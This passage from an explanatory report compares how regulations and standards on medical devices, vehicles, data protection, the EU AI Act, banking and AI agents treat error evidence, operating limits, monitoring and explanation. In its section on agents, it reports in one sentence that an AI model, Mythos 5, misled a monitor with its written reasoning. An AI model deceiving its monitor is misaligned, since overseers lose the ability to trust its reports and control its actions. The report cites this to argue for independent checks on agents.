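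The other draft concerns models that companies use to support drug applications. It defines credibility as trust in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The company states the question, describes the model's role and assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

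In one of the draft's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home without 24-hour monitoring. The model's influence and the consequences of an error are both high, so the company needs strong evidence. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch before release. A wrong volume could still be serious, but the second check lowers the model's influence and therefore its risk.

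This framework resembles the X-ray hospital's rule table, but the FDA does not set numerical thresholds, so companies must agree on them with the agency. Neither draft binds manufacturers, and final versions would not either, because FDA guidance contains recommendations. The binding requirements come from the Act, the regulations and the conditions the agency attaches to a particular product.

### Road vehicles

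Countries that apply UN Regulation 157 require approval for systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The United States does not apply the regulation and lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The regulation is strictest about what the car does at the limit of its abilities. Paragraph 5.4 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver, and then to issue a demand to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, and slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. Uber's test car, by contrast, began a one-second delay without alerting its operator.

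Manufacturers must also pass driving tests, submit to a safety audit and monitor incidents after sale. The car must carry a recorder that logs when the system was active and when it asked the driver to take over. This helps investigators establish who was driving, but not why the software classified an object as it did. The regulation does not require that decisions be explained to the driver.

In 2026 the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations took up a broader text on automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring in service. The European Union already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles in Regulation 2022/1426. Its Annex II gives an indicative limit of one death in ten million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death, or ten years for 1,000 vehicles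 that each drive 3,000 hours a year. A manufacturer therefore can't show this through road tests before launch, and has to combine simulation and track tests with an argument that they represent real traffic.

Two voluntary documents help to organise that argument. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case but does not set a pass mark for performance. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim in the case is false. For example, if Uber had claimed that its software tracked pedestrians reliably, an indicator could have counted how often the software discarded an object's history. Too high a count would have cast doubt on the claim before anyone was hurt. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on data, testing and operation for AI in road vehicles. Under that guidance, explainability can support the safety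 argument, along with properties such as robustness.

### The texts compared

In this table, "required" refers to binding texts and "recommended" to guidance, drafts and voluntary standards. "Explanation" has its narrow sense, not EASA's broader one.

| Text and status | Error evidence | Operating domain | Monitoring | Permitted action | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, Annex XI, section 1.3 (EU law) | Required: valid model | Required | Absent | Required: result adequate for its purpose | Absent |
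| OECD principles and framework (guidance) | Recommended: principle 4 | Recommended: principle 3 | Absent | Recommended: fitness for purpose | Recommended "if possible": principle 5 |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 (guidance) | Recommended: LM-04, EXP-04 | Recommended: EXP-05 | Recommended: EXP-06, EXP-07 | Recommended: EXP-18, EXP-19 | Recommended: EXP-03, EXP-10 to EXP-17 |
| US decision-support exemption, section 520(o)(1)(E) (law) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required: a professional decides | Required |
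| US eye-screening rule, 21 CFR 886.1100 (regulation) | Required: (b)(2) | Required: (b)(6), in the labelling | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Recommended: validation | Recommended: device description and labelling | Recommended: performance monitoring | Absent | Recommended where it helps users |
| UN Regulation 157 (binding where countries apply it) | Required: tests, but no error rate | Required: paragraph 5.4 | Required: Annex 4 | Required: paragraphs 5.4 and 5.5 | Absent |
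| UL 4600 (voluntary standard) | Recommended: section 12 | Recommended: section 8 | Recommended: section 16 | Recommended: section 10 | Absent |

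## General AI law, data protection, banking rules and standards for agents

Laws that apply across sectors often aim both to let a person understand and contest a decision about her and to show that a system is fit to make such decisions. The two aims are easy to confuse when one law pursues both, but two US provisions on software separate them. The rule for eye-screening software requires error rates but doesn't require an explanation for the patient. The exemption for decision-support software requires an explanation but not error rates.

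A company can explain its decisions without making accurate ones, and vice versa. A lender could tell every refused applicant exactly what her score depended on and still use a model that turns away thousands of reliable customers. Another lender could demonstrate a low error rate without giving the people it wrongly refused an explanation they could challenge.

### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 permits a company to make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the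 logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this gives her a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that it does.

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency gave her a score and stated that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But the score indicated very good credit, so the court in Vienna suspected that the agency's account did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

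The CJEU ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. The word "actually" means the explanation is legally required to be faithful, so a plausible reason for refusing CK would not be enough if the software had used a different one. A complex formula or a description of every step would also be inadequate, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

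This suggestion fits the technical evidence. As the earlier example of two lending models showed, a lender can't tell from a feature attribution whether a smaller debt would raise or lower an applicant's score. The lender would have to rerun the model with the new figure, and the result would be a fact about the model's behaviour.

The company still chooses which changes to report. Suppose the model would have accepted an applicant if she had either earned €200 more a month or lived in another postcode. Both explanations are true, but a company that reports only the first hides the one she would most want to challenge.

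Someone also has to check that the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value on each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have tested whether the agency had really used the rule it stated. The CJEU instead requires a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data to give it to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. An authority that has the formula can also check the explanation when the person can't, but this helps only people who take their complaint that far.

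The ruling doesn't require the agency to show how well its scores predict unpaid bills. A recital in the GDPR calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for minimising the risk of errors, but recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties by themselves. CK could therefore receive a complete and accurate explanation of a score that has no predictive value.

Companies that calculate scores often leave the final decision to a client. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score counts as an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just because a clerk at another company signs the refusal. The ruling is realistic, given how often people in the experiments on reliance accepted wrong outputs.

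### Explanations when a person decides

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes with a system's help. Article 86 applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and education. People significantly affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation that used it for an explanation if they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

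Knowing what role the system played in a decision can be as useful as knowing the reasons for it. An applicant who learns that the clerk looked only at the system's score has a different complaint from one who learns that the clerk found an unpaid debt.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only for high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The X-ray reader would be high-risk because it is a medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so a patient whose tumour it missed couldn't rely on Article 86. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so fully automated credit refusals fall mainly under the GDPR.

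In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published guidance in 2020 called *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. It distinguishes six types of explanation:

| Type | What a refused loan applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the model produced this result |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a review |
| Data | Which data the lender used, and how |
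| Fairness | How the lender checked for bias and unequal treatment |
| Safety and performance | How the lender made the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust |
| Impact | How the lender considered the system's effects on her and on society |

Only the rationale is an explanation in the narrow sense. An organisation needs evidence of safety and performance before it lets the system act, and the guidance presents such evidence as information for the person affected.

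That breadth would let a lender send an applicant its accuracy figures and call this an explanation, although she would still not know why it refused her. But the figures could give her another ground for complaint. If she has just moved to the country and the lender tested its model only on people with ten years of local credit history, she can argue that the model should never have scored her. An operating domain is therefore useful to the person affected as well as to the organisation, if she is told what it is.

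The British guidance is not a statutory code. Parliament has since loosened the limits on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, though people can still contest significant decisions.

### What the AI Act requires of the system

The AI Act pursues the second aim in separate articles. They mainly bind the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market:

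| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logs | The system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Which events, and in how much detail |
| 13: instructions | The provider states the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it | How to express uncertainty and describe the operating domain |
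| 14: oversight | People can interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system | How many errors they must catch |
| 15: accuracy | The system is appropriately accurate and robust, and performs consistently throughout its life | Which measure to use and what level is enough |
| 72: monitoring | The provider collects and analyses data on performance after sale | Which results should end the system's permission to act |

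The instructions must always state the system's accuracy, but they must describe its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a provider can comply without explaining each output. The Act does require the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

The choice of measure matters because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Suppose the X-ray reader's provider declares an accuracy of 94%, based on 10,000 films of which 1,000 are abnormal, so the reader got 600 films wrong. If all 600 were false alarms, it called 8,400 films normal and every one of those results was right. If all 600 were misses, it called 9,600 films normal and 6.25% of those results were wrong. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but a hospital could consider automatic reporting only in the first.

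Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that their overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a weak safeguard, and a stronger rule would require the provider or user to measure how many of the system's errors its overseers catch, as researchers did with clinicians and with people approving agents' actions. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm each match separately. This could help, but two people looking at the same misleading output may well make the same mistake.

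Article 26 is the Act's closest equivalent to a graded-action rule. It requires organisations that use an AI system to monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. In the X-ray record, by contrast, an overdue audit is enough to withdraw permission, even if nobody suspects a risk.

### Duties that wait for standards

The Act's general wording covers systems as varied as exam marking and surgical robots, and technical standards are supposed to make it precise. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has formally listed, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards, including ones on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness.

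The standards have taken longer than planned. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. The EU then postponed the duties, partly to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the requirements take effect, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties had been due to apply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

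Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier date would apply to a lender's scoring model, and the later one to the X-ray reader, which is a medical device.

The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12 to 15 and Article 26. Articles 72 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which kept its original date of 2 August 2026. Their practical effect since then is unclear, because both apply only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A refused applicant who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 can therefore expect a dispute over whether it applies yet.

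The delay is reasonable if the standards turn "appropriate" accuracy into something an assessor can check. The standards probably won't set one limit for every use, because the right limit depends on how much harm an error does. A good standard could still require providers to report the error rate among the system's automatic actions, with a confidence bound, and to specify the result at which those actions must stop.

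### Standards that combine the two aims

The US standards agency NIST covered both explanations and knowledge limits in its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under the first three principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and these explanations should be understandable to the intended audience and correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The fourth, knowledge limits, concerns whether the system should produce an output at all.

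If an X-ray reader received a film from an untested scanner, it could satisfy the first three by accurately describing how it reached a wrong answer, but the fourth would require it to withhold the answer.

NIST had a good reason to include knowledge limits as its fourth principle of explainable AI, because a system that gives a fluent reason for an answer outside its competence is more misleading than one that gives no reason. But the label "explainable AI" can also mislead, as can EASA's practice of listing domain checks among its explainability objectives. A buyer who asks for "explainable AI" might receive heat maps and no applicability test. The principle also covers only part of what a decision to act requires. It sets no limit on the error rate and doesn't require checking whether the system still performs as it did in testing.

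Two years later, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework treated "valid and reliable" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It makes the first a foundation for all the other characteristics.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover these subjects in different documents. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes what different groups want from explainability and the methods that can meet those aims. Its draft distinguishes a rationale from a justification. The specification can help an organisation choose a kind of explanation, but it doesn't establish what a system may do unsupervised.

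ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety, deals more directly with permission to act. Functional safety is the engineering of systems whose failure could injure someone, such as the control that stops a press when a hand is in the way. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure the first class with existing safety standards. The second class needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For the third class, engineers can't identify additional methods that would be sufficient.

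The report also classifies how engineers use the AI. A network might make decisions within a safety function, help engineers during development, or run in a separate part of the machine where it can't interfere with safety. The same technology can therefore be acceptable in one role but not another. Explainability is one of several properties engineers should consider, along with the degree of automation and the complexity of the surroundings. As a technical report, the document contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a further series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply them.

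### Models in banks

Bank supervisors have dealt with this problem for longer than most AI regulators. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also adopted the new text, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

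It divides the validation of a model into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions and data.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Explanation is optional in the first part. A bank that can't usefully evaluate a model's theoretical basis may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Neither replaces outcomes analysis, so the bank would still need to check even an easily understood model against real results.

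The guidance also warns that an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it considers suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. These controls are graded actions, but the guidance sets no thresholds for them.

In American consumer lending, the most detailed guidance on how to validate a model isn't binding. The Federal Reserve states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Lenders do have a legal duty to explain refusals, because the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons.

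Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with real results, so it usually can't show whether a bank was wrong to refuse an applicant, because the bank doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid. If a bank refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants, it has outcomes only for the other 7,000. A model could wrongly refuse hundreds of people and still appear highly accurate in every comparison.

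Canada's financial supervisor published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers AI and older kinds of model, from design to withdrawal. Under the guideline, institutions should rate each model's risk on factors that include its autonomy and its effect on customers, and apply stricter controls to models with higher ratings. The same model therefore counts as riskier when it decides by itself.

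*Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors worldwide, considers models that nobody can adequately explain. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong argue that supervisors may need to accept a complex model's limited explainability in exchange for better performance, if the bank assesses the risks properly and adds adequate safeguards.

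They are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. For these calculations, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain types of risk or impose an output floor. The international Basel rules already include a floor of 72.5%. In simplified terms, if the standard method requires €100 million of capital and the bank's own model requires only €40 million, the bank must still hold €72.5 million.

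A floor limits the harm from a model's error even when nobody understands the cause, much as a simple controller limits what a robot's complex controller can do. The proposal is therefore convincing for capital, but less so for decisions about individuals, because an applicant who is wrongly refused gets no loan at all.

### What agents need before they act

The revised US guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. In November 2026 the OCC addressed them separately in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. The framework covers ordinary commercial systems. Its title uses the term that US government documents now apply to what they previously called artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026).

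The framework suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank delegates and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This ranking is right because a wrong payment may be impossible to recover, whereas a person can discard a bad draft, even if the model that wrote it may be harder to explain.

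Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might document before deployment: what the agent is for, who may start it, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The factors for rating a use include reversibility and explainability. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

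Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. If an agent makes 1,000 payments without an error, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 0.3%. At 10,000 payments a month, that rate would still allow up to 30 wrong payments. A cap on the size of each payment may therefore do more for safety than another thousand tests. The framework sets no requirements for banks. The OCC has announced that it and the other agencies plan to ask for public comment on generative AI and agents.

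Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations first decide whether a task suits an agent, then limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should set checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. Before deployment, they should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. They should then release it gradually and monitor it.

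The framework also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time. This is one of its most useful recommendations, because people approved many unsafe requests in the experiments on agents. The framework doesn't set a limit on how many unsafe requests an approver may let through or on an agent's error rate.

NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) promises support for industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST says elsewhere that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Without these, a bank may be unable to tell whether a customer or her software ordered a transfer.

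NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asks how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how to give it only the access it needs when its actions aren't fully predictable. The permission designs researchers have tested, such as short-lived certificates for each request, offer partial answers.

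The same paper raises the question of how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A statement of intent is an explanation given in advance. Mythos 5 misled a monitor with its written reasoning, which is a reason not to rely on such statements alone. Software could compare the stated intent with the actual request and block any action that doesn't match, but a match should not allow anything the agent's permissions forbid.

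Proof that an agent is authorized to act is also not evidence that it is reliable. An agent with a verified identity and a valid mandate can still pay the wrong supplier. The public frameworks are further along on what an agent may do than on how often it gets permitted actions wrong.

### Box-ticking or a means of challenge

Critics doubt that explanation duties help the people they are meant to protect. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives people an illusion of control although most lack the time and expertise to use it. A company can send everyone the required explanation without changing its model. Individuals must then find the faults themselves, though each sees only her own case.

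Others consider an explanation indispensable because people can't challenge a decision without one. Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the GDPR's "meaningful information" should at least enable people to exercise their rights. The CJEU similarly reasoned that people can't fully use their right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

CK's case supports both sides. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the enforcement authority decided that the agency had already told her enough. The CJEU ruled more than five years after that first judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month. But without a right to ask, CK would probably never have learned that the score she received contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

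The experiments on reliance don't settle the dispute, because they tested whether explanations help people judge a system's advice. A refused applicant often knows a decisive fact that the system lacks, such as that she has repaid a debt still on her file, whereas a clinician looking at a heat map seldom does. An explanation can therefore be a good way to expose a particular mistake even if it is a poor check on the system's accuracy.

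Regulators could measure whether that happens often enough if they knew how many people ask for an explanation, how many then contest the decision and how many succeed. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act already makes online platforms publish similar figures, including how many moderation decisions they reversed after complaints and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires lenders to publish such figures.

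A lender could also learn from reversals about the refusals that outcomes analysis leaves out, but it couldn't calculate an error rate from them. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid, 60 of those 300 complain, and the lender reverses 40 refusals. Going by reversals, the lender would estimate that about 1.3% of refusals were wrong, when the true figure is 10%. For a better estimate, it could ask experienced staff to review a random sample of refusals, or lend small amounts to a few randomly chosen applicants the model refused and see who repays.
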